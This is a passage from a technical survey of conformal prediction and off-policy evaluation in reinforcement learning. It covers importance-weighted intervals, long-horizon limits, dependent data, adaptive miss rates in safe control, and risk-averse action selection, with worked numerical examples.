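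The 2025 simulations used an 80 per cent coverage target, 2,000 cases and a deliberately wrong model of the reward distribution. The method of Taufiq and colleagues generally fell short of the target, while intervals based on rejection sampling reached it in most of the 1,000 runs. Lowering δ to 0.01 made the rejection-sampling intervals only moderately longer.

### Whole trajectories

When an agent makes a series of decisions, a case is a whole trajectory. Foffano and colleagues take the starting state as X and the sum of rewards over H steps as Y. Because Y is the return of a single trajectory, their interval is a prediction interval for the next return, although they describe it as an interval for the value function.

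The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and environment probabilities. The environment probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel when one trajectory probability is divided by the other, leaving the product of the trajectory's H action ratios. The weight w(x, y) is the average of this product over the behaviour policy's trajectories that start in x and return y. With few states and few possible returns, the engineer can estimate it by grouping training trajectories and averaging within each group. Foffano and colleagues also considered two other methods. Simulating trajectories from a fitted model of the environment took too much computation. The other method was to train a neural network to predict the weight, but for long horizons most trajectories have a ratio near zero and a few have a very large ratio, so the network tends to learn to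 output zero.

Accurate weights can still leave the interval much too long. Suppose quantile models trained on the behaviour policy's data predict returns between 20 and 34 for some state, but the target policy's returns would lie between 30 and 44. With the usual score for conformalized quantile regression, weighting raises the margin to about 10, and the method extends the interval by that amount at both ends, giving 10 to 44. This interval covers the target policy's returns, but it is still centred on 27, the middle of the range predicted for the behaviour policy.

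Foffano and colleagues recentre it with separate weighted quantiles for the two ends, each at α/2. In this example the margin is −10 at the lower end and +10 at the upper, so the interval runs from 30 to 44 and its length falls from 34 to 14. Their other remedy drops the quantile models and uses the return itself as the score. The interval then runs between two weighted quantiles of the recorded returns. (Zhang's and Wan's methods largely avoid the problem because they train their quantile models on the kept cases, which already follow the target policy.)

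The 2023 experiments used a standard inventory problem, in which a shop with room for 10 items decides each day how many to order. The behaviour and target policies all followed a near-optimal rule but sometimes ordered a random number, the behaviour policy 40 per cent of the time and the target policies between 15 and 65 per cent. At 20 steps, symmetric scores reached the intended 90 per cent coverage for every target policy, but their intervals widened in both directions as the policies moved apart. Asymmetric scores shifted the intervals instead, which gave better coverage with shorter intervals. A baseline estimated the target policy's quantiles by importance sampling, without calibration, and its coverage fell as the policies diverged. At 40 steps, its coverage came near 90 per cent only when the two policies were almost the same.

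The four studies differ in their requirements and guarantees. Their results come from different tasks, so the last column is not a ranking.

| Study | Decisions | Inputs besides the records | Guarantee | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taufiq and colleagues | One | Models of the outcomes and the behaviour policy | Average coverage of at least 1 − α − Δ | 0.90 to 0.91 at a target of 0.90; length 9.1 to 10.0 |
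| Zhang and colleagues | One or a few, discrete actions | Behaviour probabilities | Average coverage of 1 − α if they are known; otherwise only in the limit | 0.896 to 0.910 at a target of 0.90 |
| Wan and colleagues | One, any actions | Behaviour probabilities, bounded ratios | PAC, with miss rate α if they are known and α + Δ if not | Target of 0.80 reached in most runs; length grows moderately as δ falls |
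| Foffano and colleagues | A whole trajectory | Both policies, estimated trajectory weights | Average coverage of at least 1 − α − Δ | Target of 0.90 reached at 20 steps; shorter than symmetric intervals |

### Overlap and hidden confounders

Every method in the table assumes overlap, meaning that the behaviour policy sometimes takes any action that the target policy might take in the same state. If a hospital never gave a drug to patients with kidney disease, its records cannot show how those patients would respond to it. The true weight for such cases is infinite, but an estimated behaviour policy may give the missing action a small positive probability, which makes the weight finite and hides the problem. Partial overlap satisfies the theorems' assumptions but requires more data. Taufiq and colleagues warn that their estimated weights become unreliable when overlap is weak.

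The methods also assume that there are no hidden confounders, meaning unrecorded facts that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose doctors can see that half their patients are frail but don't record it, and they give a drug to 80 per cent of the frail patients and 20 per cent of the others. On a health score, frail patients reach 50 without the drug and 60 with it, and the others reach 80 and 90. Giving the drug to everyone would produce an average of 75. But the treated patients in the records average 66 and the untreated 74, so a drug that adds 10 for everyone appears to do harm. Weights based on the recorded treatment rate of 50 per cent do not change these averages, and data from more patients would not remove the bias.

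An automated system can sometimes avoid this by logging the probability with which it chose each action. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that importance weights built from these logged probabilities remain correct even if the records omit some of the system's inputs. In the example, treated frail patients would get weight 1/0.8 and other treated patients 1/0.2, making the weighted average the correct 75. Doctors do not log such probabilities, so for their records the assumption has to rest on knowledge of how they decide.

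### Why long horizons defeat the weights

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two equally likely actions at each of 20 steps, and the target policy is deterministic. A recorded trajectory has nonzero weight only if all 20 actions match the target policy's, which has probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The chance of finding at least one match among 100,000 recorded trajectories is 9 per cent. A finite bound at α = 0.1 requires at least nine matching trajectories, and the engineer would have to record about 9.4 million trajectories to expect that many.

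Random target policies cause a milder form of the same problem. In the pseudo-policy example, 32 per cent of cases were kept after a single decision. If each of five decisions kept that share, about 7 of 2,000 trajectories would remain. Zhang and colleagues note that this loss is exponential and unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment. They tested up to five stages, and coverage was generally near the target. In the inventory problem, the largest possible weight for the most random target policy is about 16,500 at 20 steps and 270 million at 40.

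The literature calls this the curse of horizon. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes it as an exponential term in the amount of data needed to evaluate even one policy, and notes that avoiding it by keeping the weights small limits the target policy to ones very close to the behaviour policy. If no action is more than 1.05 times as likely under the target policy as under the behaviour policy, the weights stay below 2.7 over 20 steps but can reach 132 over 100. Gan and colleagues use pseudo-returns, which need weights for only a few steps but rely on a learned model for the rest of the return.

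The mean return allows a different escape, because it is a sum of expected rewards, and each of these depends only on how often the policy visits each state and action. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) uses this approach, called marginal importance sampling, to weight each reward by

w(s, a) = (visit frequency under the target policy) / (visit frequency in the data)

If earlier actions do not affect the current state, the matching action at step 20 has weight 2 instead of 2²⁰. The weights are still large and the estimate is imprecise when the target policy often visits states that are rare in the data.

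Visit frequencies alone cannot give a prediction interval, because they do not determine the distribution of the return. Suppose a trip has two rewards, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The return is 0 or 2 if the rewards always agree and exactly 1 if they always differ, although its mean is 1 in both cases.

Structural assumptions can also remove the exponential dependence on the horizon when estimating the mean return. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) assumes that value functions are linear in d known features and that the data cover what policies can visit, up to a constant C. A number of trajectories proportional to C⁵H⁷d³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is then enough for an error of at most ε. Doubling the horizon H from 20 to 40 steps multiplies this number by 128, while the number needed for exact matches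 in the two-action example would grow a millionfold. Because of these assumptions, the result is no longer distribution-free.

### Bounding the average instead of the next case

A patient about to start a treatment wants to know what could happen in their own case, while a company deciding whether to replace the policy that chooses its advertisements mostly wants to know whether the new policy is better on average. More data can bring a lower bound on the average return close to the true average, but a bound on the next return must still account for the randomness in a single outcome.

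Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, give a lower bound on the target policy's mean return. They rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply each by its trajectory's importance weight. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's mean rescaled return. They then derive the lower bound from this average using a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value.

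Most such inequalities depend on the largest possible value, which is very large here. In a simplified Mountain Car task with 20 steps, a weighted return could in principle exceed a billion, although the largest among 100,000 recorded trajectories was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier for averages of returns, gave a 95 per cent lower bound of −5,831,000 on the mean, which cannot be negative.

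Thomas and colleagues cut off every weighted return at a threshold c. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the cut-off values is also a lower bound on the original mean. If Ȳ is the average of the n cut-off values and v their sample variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the mean return is at least

Ȳ − √( 2v ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

A small threshold c discards too much of the mean, and a large one inflates the last two terms. The method sets c using a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest, because c must not depend on the values it cuts. In the Mountain Car task, the best threshold was about 100 and the bound was 0.154. The best of the older inequalities gave a bound of 0.055, and it applies only if a single policy produced all the data.

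The method cuts off large weights but does not make matching trajectories more common, so its bounds are loose when the horizon is long. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes high-confidence evaluation as relatively underdeveloped and says that bounds based on importance sampling are often overly conservative.

### Bounding the whole return distribution

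A mean can hide rare disasters. Chandak and colleagues therefore bound the probability F(g) that the target policy's return is at most g, for all g at once. Their estimate adds up the importance weights ρᵢ of the recorded trajectories with returns of at most g:

F̂(g) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ 1{ Gᵢ ≤ g }

Here 1{ } equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a fixed g this is an average of weighted values, so the inequality of Thomas and colleagues can bound it. Chandak and colleagues apply it at a few chosen returns, with miss rates that add up to δ. Since F never decreases, the bounds at those returns also limit F between them, giving a band that contains the whole curve with probability at least 1 − δ.

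Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100, and the band limits the probability of a return of 20 or less to at most 0.1, and of 50 or less to at most 0.4. The worst distribution inside the band places probability 0.1 at 0, 0.3 at 20 and 0.6 at 50 (strictly, just above 20 and just above 50). Its mean is 36, its 20th percentile is 20, and the average of its worst fifth is 10. Whenever the band holds, all three values are lower bounds on the same quantities for the target policy, so the engineer can decide which one matters after seeing the data.

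The 2021 tests included a simulator of diabetes treatment, a recommender system and a navigation task. The bounds on the mean were often close to those from the specialised method of Thomas and colleagues, even though the 2021 method also bounded every other quantity. Bounds on the variance and on tail averages needed more data than bounds on the median, because they depend on rare returns. Resampling the data (the bootstrap) gave much tighter bounds, but these might not hold at the stated rate.

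The band also gives an interval for the return in the next case. Its lower limit on the 5th percentile and upper limit on the 95th enclose at least 90 per cent of the target policy's returns whenever the band holds, which is a PAC guarantee. But the interval is the same for every starting state, so it has to be wide enough for all of them. In Taufiq and colleagues' simulation, the comparison method with the same limitation produced intervals more than four times as long as the conformal ones. The band also relies on the trajectory weights, and Chandak and colleagues state that the variance of their estimates grows exponentially with the horizon.

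## Dependent data, retrained critics and changing policies

Even when the policy never changes, steps from the same trajectory tend to be similar and carry less information than independent cases. Suppose a robot records ten trips of 100 steps each, and the critic's error depends only on the weight of the parcel, which stays the same throughout a trip. The 1,000 recorded errors then take only ten different values. For α = 0.01 the usual rank is 991, so the margin equals the error of the worst trip. A new trip's error stays within that margin with probability 10/11, or about 91 per cent instead of 99. Counting each trip as one case would give an infinite margin, because ten trips are too few for a finite 99 per cent bound.

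At α = 0.2 the average coverage is 9/11, which meets the target of 0.8, but coverage varies far more between calibration sets than the engineer would expect. Its standard deviation is 0.11, compared with 0.013 for 1,000 independent cases, and 15 per cent of calibration sets give coverage below 0.70.

Errors usually vary within a trip too, so less information is lost than in this example, but the loss can still be large. If misses at any two steps of the same trip have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 steps give an estimate of the miss rate about as precise as 92 independent steps would (1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1)).

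### One score per trajectory

If every trajectory starts from an independently drawn state and follows the same fixed policy, the trajectories are exchangeable even though the steps within them are not. Scores computed from each trajectory by the same fixed rule are then exchangeable too, so the rank argument applies with n equal to the number of trajectories.

The rule for choosing a score from each trajectory determines what the bound covers. Scoring the return error at the start of each trajectory gives a bound on the return of a new trajectory. Tabbara and colleagues score one random step per trajectory, which gives a bound for a random step of a new trajectory. At 90 per cent coverage, such a bound might fail at one step in ten on every trajectory, or at every step on one trajectory in ten. A bound that covers all the steps of a trajectory at once requires the score to be the trajectory's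 largest error.

Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, use the largest error to put a band around, for example, the total reward collected up to each step. Quantile models first predict a range for every step from the starting state. For each calibration trajectory, let xₜ be the distance by which the total reward at step t falls outside its range, or zero if it falls inside. The score is

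c = maxₜ ( xₜ / σₜ )

where σₜ is the typical size of xₜ, estimated on separate trajectories. The band for a new trip extends the predicted range by q̂σₜ at both ends. Suppose a trajectory leaves its range by 1 at step 10, where σ is 0.5, and by 4 at step 50, where σ is 4. The scaled distances are 2 and 1, so the score is 2. If q̂ is 1.5, the band does not contain this trajectory, because it extends the range at step 10 by only 0.75.

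Alternatively, one can construct a separate interval for each step and divide the allowed miss rate among them. For 50 steps and α = 0.1, each interval needs a miss rate of 0.002 and so at least 499 calibration trajectories, while the largest-error score needs nine. Separate intervals are also too wide when the errors at different steps are correlated. In a simulation of ten quantities with pairwise correlations of 0.9, they were 33 per cent wider at α = 0.2.

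Dietterich and Hostetler tested the bands on two simulated tasks. In one, a policy removes tamarisk, an invasive plant, from a river network over 50 steps. The other consists of 57-step battles in the video game StarCraft 2 in which one side receives a random number of reinforcements. They tried four miss rates and four dataset sizes, for 16 settings per task, and measured coverage on 5,000 further trajectories. They counted the coverage target as met if the measured coverage reached it after allowing for sampling error. The uncalibrated quantile models never met the target. The calibrated bands met it in all 16 tamarisk settings but in only 6 of the StarCraft settings.

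Those shortfalls are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets. A PAC-type correction, which replaces the quantile of the scores with an upper confidence bound on that quantile, met the target in all 16 StarCraft settings. Dietterich and Hostetler advise using at least 500 trajectories even with this correction.

The StarCraft misses also clustered in states where the agent's side had many more units than its opponent. At α = 0.1, the miss rate was significantly above 10 per cent in 13 of the 21 starting states where the agent's side led by at least ten units. It was about 38 per cent when the agent's side had 20 units against 7. One suggested remedy is to calibrate such regions separately.

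### The probability of meeting a target

A user may prefer to specify an acceptable range for the total reward and ask how likely the policy is to achieve a total within it. In *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, Guyer and Dietterich (2022) estimate this probability at every step so that the system can alert the user when success becomes too unlikely.

Ordinary conformalized quantile regression cannot simply run in reverse. If the 80 per cent interval needs widening and the 90 per cent interval needs narrowing, the two corrected intervals can coincide, and nobody could tell which probability belongs to the result. Guyer and Dietterich therefore correct probabilities instead of rewards. Their model F̂(y | x) estimates the probability that the final reward is at most y, given the current state x, and the score is

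s(x, y) = | ½ − F̂(y | x) |

To estimate the probability of ending at or below 15, one compares F̂(15 | x) with the values of F̂ at the rewards the calibration episodes reached. Suppose F̂(15 | x) is 0.3 and 40 of 99 calibration episodes had a value below 0.3. The corrected estimate is 40/100 plus a half-step of 1/200, or 0.405. The probability of landing inside the target range is the difference between the corrected estimates at its two ends.

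The tests used the same two tasks, each with 2,500 episodes for training, 2,500 for calibration and 5,000 for testing. Intervals with an 80 per cent target, computed at the start of each episode, covered 80.3 per cent of final rewards in StarCraft and 79.9 per cent in the tamarisk task. Over all steps, the predicted probabilities of success differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.013 and 0.004 respectively. Guyer and Dietterich did not report the same figures for the uncorrected model, so it is unclear how much calibration contributed. The guarantee holds at each step separately, on average over states and targets. It does not limit false or missed alarms over an episode in which the system checks the probability dozens of times.

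### Thinning a long trajectory

A plant that runs continuously may supply only one trajectory. If it follows a fixed policy and its next state depends only on the current one, its states form a Markov chain. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) bounds the coverage that split conformal prediction can lose on such data. The bound depends on the mixing time t_mix, the number of steps after which the probability of any event is within ¼ of its long-run value, whatever the starting state.

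If the calibration data start from the long-run distribution and are independent of the training data, the loss is at most

u + exp( −2nu² / (9 t_mix) )

for any positive u. The best choice of u makes the loss shrink roughly in proportion to √( t_mix ln n / n ). With a mixing time of 10 steps, the smallest value of the bound is 0.42 for 1,000 calibration steps and 0.054 for 100,000. A nominal 90 per cent interval is therefore guaranteed only 48 per cent coverage in the first case and about 85 per cent in the second.

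Keeping only every K-th step gives a much better bound when K is large enough. Steps far apart are almost independent, so replacing the kept steps with truly independent ones hardly changes the probability of a miss. If β(K) measures the dependence that remains after K steps, the loss is at most

2 (n/K) β(K)

Suppose there are 10,000 steps and β(K) = 0.9ᴷ. For K = 50 the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. For K = 100 it is 0.005, but only 100 scores remain. Zheng and Proutiere show that the best K grows in proportion to t_mix ln n, and that the loss then shrinks like t_mix / (n ln n).

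In experiments, ordinary split conformal prediction achieved much higher coverage than its worst-case bound guarantees. Coverage approached the target as data accumulated, both in a slowly mixing random walk and in a simulated series where each value depended on the last. On minute-by-minute exchange rates and hourly electricity prices, thinning made little difference because coverage was already near the target.

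Such results still depend on the data. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) constructs a series whose scores are usually independent but, with a small probability, rise at every step. When they rise, the newest score exceeds all the earlier ones, so the interval always fails. If this happens 2 per cent of the time, a nominal 90 per cent interval covers the true value about 88 per cent of the time. Thinning the series to every K-th score would not help, because those scores also rise.

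The parcel example has the same difficulty. Keeping every tenth step still leaves ten parcels, and randomly subsampling a replay buffer, as Gan and colleagues do, does not add more. Only more trips provide more information about something that stays fixed for a whole trip.

### Retraining and reuse

All of these guarantees assume a fixed critic, but training keeps changing it. Suppose the delivery robot's retrained critic predicts 5 more than before on every trip. With the old margin of 7, its lower bound would have held on only 7 of the 19 calibration trips. Recomputing the errors with the new critic gives a margin of 12 and restores the guarantee, provided that training did not use the calibration trips and the policy is still the same. (UNIQ, the conformal correction for offline learning, recalibrates periodically during training.)

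Recalibrating repeatedly on the same trips breaks the guarantee if the results influence training, just as choosing between models on the calibration set does. Suppose ten critics are equally good, their errors are independent of each other, and nine trips set each critic's margin at α = 0.1. Each critic's coverage averages 0.90, but the coverage of the one with the smallest margin averages 0.73. Successive versions of a real critic make similar errors on the same trips, so coverage would usually fall less. However, hundreds of rounds of training give many more opportunities to select a version whose margin is small by luck, and an algorithm that trains directly to reduce the margin can fit the calibration trips even more closely.

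If the engineer has no separate trips for the final margin but fixed the ten candidates in advance, calibrating each one at α/10 restores the guarantee by the union bound. At α = 0.1, this requires at least 99 trips instead of nine.

### When acting on a bound changes the data

Even when the data are fresh, the agent's use of the bound affects which situations they cover. If the delivery robot goes out only when its lower bound is at least 15, it will make fewer trips on wet floors. Later training and calibration sets will then contain few such trips, and the critic may get worse on wet floors without much effect on average coverage.

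*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a setting in which the choice of each new input may depend on all earlier data, while the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. Immediate rewards fit this description, but returns often do not, because the return from the same starting state changes when the agent acts differently later in the episode. Importance weights can correct for the difference between two policies, but *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that weights for individual samples do not account for the dependence created by using earlier data to determine the policy.

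A policy change can also alter the data through other people's reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider a car that keeps a safety margin around a pedestrian's predicted path. If calibration shows that the margin can shrink, the car drives differently, and the pedestrian may respond by walking differently. The prediction errors collected before the change then no longer describe the pedestrian's behaviour.

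Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method starts with a margin known to be safe, such as 2 metres. In each round, the car drives repeatedly under its current plan, and the engineer computes a margin q from the largest prediction error on each run. Before changing the plan, the engineer adds βd to q, where d is the largest planned change in the car's controls at any step and β is a bound on how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change. If q is 1.2 metres, β is 0.5 and d is 0.4, the margin for the new plan is 1.4 metres. Since the new plan depends on the margin, they also derive conditions under which the plan and margin converge.

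This gives a safety guarantee for every round instead of only in the long run, but it requires a known limit on the pedestrian's reactions, which the calibration errors alone cannot provide. The method also needs at least 150 runs per round at α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, because it uses Vovk's formula for a stricter miss rate to get a PAC guarantee.

### Adjusting the miss rate online

When nobody can bound the change in advance, an agent can correct its margin after observing misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a working value αₜ and update it after each outcome:

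αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η( α − missₜ )

Here missₜ is 1 if the interval failed and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens later intervals, and each success raises αₜ by 0.001. The predictor and the score may change at every step. Cuonzo and Deliu use this update in their bandit experiments, and *CAS* (2026) uses it for a search agent whose policy keeps changing during training.

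The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

(number of misses) − Tα = ( α₁ − α_{T+1} ) / η

The working value cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so αₜ must rise. Above 1 the interval is empty and always misses, so αₜ must fall. Hence

| (number of misses)/T − α | ≤ ( max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + η ) / (Tη)

For T = 10,000, η = 0.01 and α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.91/100 = 0.0091, so with a target miss rate of 0.1, the number of misses lies between 909 and 1,091, whatever the data. For T = 100, the right-hand side is 0.91, which guarantees almost nothing.

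A larger η tightens the bound but makes the intervals swing between very wide and very narrow. Gibbs and Candès set η to 0.005 when predicting the volatility of 12 stocks. Their method's coverage stayed close to its target throughout, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when intervals with a fixed α failed badly.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the average over the data stream. All of the roughly 1,000 misses allowed in 10,000 steps could happen near a staircase. Misses can also come in runs. Starting from αₜ = 0.1 with η = 0.01, up to 12 in a row are possible before the interval becomes infinite.

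Delayed returns weaken the method further, because each update depends on whether the last interval contained the actual return. A robot that bounds its remaining return at each of 100 steps cannot check any of those bounds until the trip ends. If the critic has become unreliable, all 100 bounds may be wrong before the first correction.

### Two uses in safe control

One way to avoid the delay is to calibrate on the one-step target. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) does this for a critic that estimates how safe an action is. One step later, the method compares the estimate with a target computed partly from the critic's next estimate, and counts only overestimates as errors. The main controller acts if the estimate exceeds a threshold by more than the current margin. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over. With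 a threshold of 0.14, for example, an estimate of 0.30 passes if the margin is 0.10 but not if it is 0.20.

In two simulated driving tasks with camera input, this rule led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in situations unlike the training data. The theorem is less reassuring, because it covers the critic's next estimate, which can be wrong in the same way as the current one. It also limits misses as a share of all steps. Huriot and colleagues state the same limit for the steps on which the main controller acts, but this does not follow from the theorem. If that controller acts on only a fifth of the steps, a miss rate of 10 per cent overall could mean that half of its steps are misses.

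*When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the update to a learned model that predicts changes in the environment, and evaluates safety under the worst prediction error within the margin. An infinite margin would make every action look unsafe, so the method caps the margin at a value calibrated on whole trajectories. The cap adds an allowance to the bound on the miss rate, which is the share of steps with errors beyond the margin. With a target of 0.1, an allowance of 0.05, a step size of 0.05 and 200 steps, the miss rate is at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.245, with a probability set by the calibration. This guarantee again requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, so a controller that visits different states because of the margin would need new calibration trajectories.

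## Choosing actions by their lower bounds

The simplest rule for an agent with a lower bound for each available action is to take the action with the highest bound. This rule is optimal for agents with a particular kind of goal, but the highest of several bounds is the one most likely to be wrong. Most of the theory concerns a single decision, such as picking a treatment for one patient.

### Risk aversion and pessimism

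At the junction from the first example, route A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise, an average of 9.1, while route B always returns 9. A robot that knows these probabilities exactly may still choose route B to avoid the chance of getting only 1. This is risk aversion, and more data would not change the choice.

Now suppose the robot cares only about the average return but has to estimate how often the door on route A is open. It found the door open on nine trips out of ten, so its best estimate is 0.9. Somewhat lower probabilities also fit the records, and route A is better only if the probability is above 0.889. A robot is pessimistic if it takes route B because the probability might be lower than that.

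Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, represent such doubt by a credal set, which contains every distribution that fits the data well enough. The set can, for instance, include every probability of an open door that makes the records at least 15 per cent as likely as the best estimate does. After ten trips the lowest such probability is 0.63, which gives route A an average return of 6.7. After 100 trips with the same share of open doors, the lowest probability is 0.83 and the average return is 8.5. After about 3,000 trips the lowest plausible average exceeds 9, and the pessimistic robot switches to route A.

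Löhr and colleagues use one rule with separate parameters for the attitude toward the critic's error and the attitude toward the randomness of a single episode. A conformal lower bound on the return covers both with a single margin, so the two attitudes can't be set separately.

### Value at risk and the utility certificate

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) works out what a risk-averse agent needs to know. The agent observes x, such as a chest X-ray, and picks an action a without knowing the outcome y, such as the patient's true condition. The utility u(a, y) measures how good action a is if the outcome is y. An action's value at risk is the highest utility that it reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 0.05, the value at risk is 1 for route A and 9 for route B, so the robot takes route B. At α = 0.2, it is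 10 for route A, because a shut door is now rare enough to ignore.

Finding the value at risk for every x requires the distribution of outcomes given x, which is usually unknown. Kiyani and colleagues therefore use a weaker, marginal form. The policy a(x) comes with a utility certificate ν(x), a utility level stated in advance for each x, such that

P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

The probability is an average over all x. Among the pairs of policies and certificates that meet this requirement, the goal is to find the one with the highest average certificate.

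The marginal form lets the agent choose where the misses fall. Suppose that half of all days are dry and α is 0.1. On dry days the robot's best route returns 10 with probability 0.8 and 4 otherwise, and on wet days its best route always returns 6. If the miss rate had to be at most 0.1 on each kind of day, the certificates would be 4 on dry days and 6 on wet days, an average of 5. The marginal form limits only the miss rate over all days, so the agent can use a certificate of 10 on dry days, which fails on a fifth of those days and therefore a tenth of all days. The average certificate rises to 8, but coverage on dry days is only 80 per cent.

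### The best worst case

When the outcome is a category, such as a diagnosis, conformal prediction gives a set C(x) of possible outcomes instead of an interval. The max-min rule selects the action whose lowest utility over the outcomes in C(x) is highest. Kiyani and colleagues use the following utilities for chest X-rays.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
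|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains "normal" and "COVID-19", the lowest utility is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics or quarantine, and 4 for testing. The rule therefore selects testing, with a certificate of 4. An agent that maximises expected utility would instead take no action if it gave "normal" a probability of 70 per cent and "COVID-19" 30 per cent, because no action would then have an expected utility of 7 and testing only 5.2.

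Simeone gives short proofs of the two main results for a single x with a known distribution. When the set contains the true outcome, the action's utility is at least its lowest utility over the set, so the certificate holds at least as often as the set contains the true outcome. The second proof starts with the action that has the highest value at risk, v. The outcomes for which its utility is at least v form a set with coverage of at least 1 − α, and applying the max-min rule to this set gives a certificate of v. An agent that receives only a well-chosen set can therefore match one that knows the whole distribution.

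Kiyani and colleagues prove the same equivalence for the marginal form. They also prove that, for α below 0.5, if the agent knows only a given set's coverage, no other rule for using the set achieves more than the max-min rule under the least favourable distribution. If the utility is the return itself and each action has its own interval, the max-min rule picks the action with the highest lower bound.

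### Risk-Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), designs prediction sets for the decision, whereas making the sets as small as possible does not depend on utilities. RAC starts from any trained model that gives each outcome a probability.

1. For each x and each coverage level t, find the highest utility that some action reaches with probability t according to the model.
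2. Choose t for each x by maximising this utility plus βt. The number β acts as a price on coverage and is the same for every x. In the example of dry and wet days, any β between 0 and 30 gives coverage of 0.8 on dry days and 1 on wet days.
3. Put into the set every outcome for which the chosen action reaches its utility level.
4. Find the lowest β at which the sets contain at least a fraction 1 − α of the true outcomes, counting the calibration cases and the new case together. Since the new outcome is unknown, repeat this for each possible outcome, and keep the outcomes that lie in the set computed for them.

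If the cases are exchangeable, the resulting certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is. A poor model leads to lower certificates.

The medical test used the utilities above and a public collection of chest X-rays, a tenth of which were used for calibration. Kiyani and colleagues compared RAC with an agent that maximised expected utility under a calibrated model. That agent took no action for over 60 per cent of the patients with COVID-19. With α = 0.02, RAC brought this below 10 per cent, while average utility fell by less than 5 per cent. The second test used film ratings from 1 to 5, where recommending a film with rating y had utility y − 3 and not recommending it had utility 0. With α = 0.05, RAC recommended 75 per cent fewer films rated 1 or 2, while average utility fell by 15 per cent. In both tests, RAC gave higher average certificates than the max-min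 rule did with three other kinds of conformal set.

The guarantee is only an average over all patients, so the drop in untreated COVID-19 cases is an empirical result. The results also depend on the utilities, which the researchers drew up with the help of AI.

### How bad the worst cases are

Value at risk ignores how bad the worst fraction α of cases are. If a shut door returned −1,000 instead of 1, route A would have the same value at risk of 10 at α = 0.2, so the robot would still take it.

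Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average utility over the worst fraction α of cases. For route A at α = 0.2, half of that fraction are trips with a shut door, which return 1, and the other half return 10. The CVaR is therefore 5.5, and it would be −495 if a shut door returned −1,000. Route B has a CVaR of 9, so an agent that maximises CVaR takes route B in either case. An equivalent formula is convenient for optimisation:

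CVaR(U) = max over v of { v − E[ max(0, v − U) ] / α }

The value at risk is one choice of v that attains this maximum. For route A, v = 10 gives 10 − 0.9/0.2 = 5.5.

Prediction sets can also take account of what lies outside them. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider an agent that wants a high expected utility but knows only that the set has coverage of at least 1 − α. If m_in is an action's lowest utility inside the set and m_out its lowest utility outside, its expected utility could be as low as

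m_in − α × max(0, m_in − m_out)

and the agent takes the action for which this number is highest. Suppose that α is 0.05 and the set for an X-ray contains only "normal". No action then scores 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.5 and testing scores 4, so the choice is the same as under the max-min rule. If leaving a sick patient untreated had a utility of −200, no action would score −0.5, and the agent would order tests. The max-min rule would still send the patient home. The formula assumes that the set has its coverage at every x, whereas Wang and Dobriban's algorithm guarantees coverage only on average.

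Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, calibrate CVaR directly. They work with losses, so the worst cases are the highest ones. For each of m thresholds t, the agent picks the actions that minimise the expected loss in excess of t according to a model. On n held-out cases, the engineer then computes

t + (average excess over t) / α + B √( ln(m/δ) / 2n )

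where B is the largest possible value of the excess divided by α. With probability at least 1 − δ, this is an upper bound on the CVaR for all the thresholds at once, so the engineer can use any threshold for which it meets the target.

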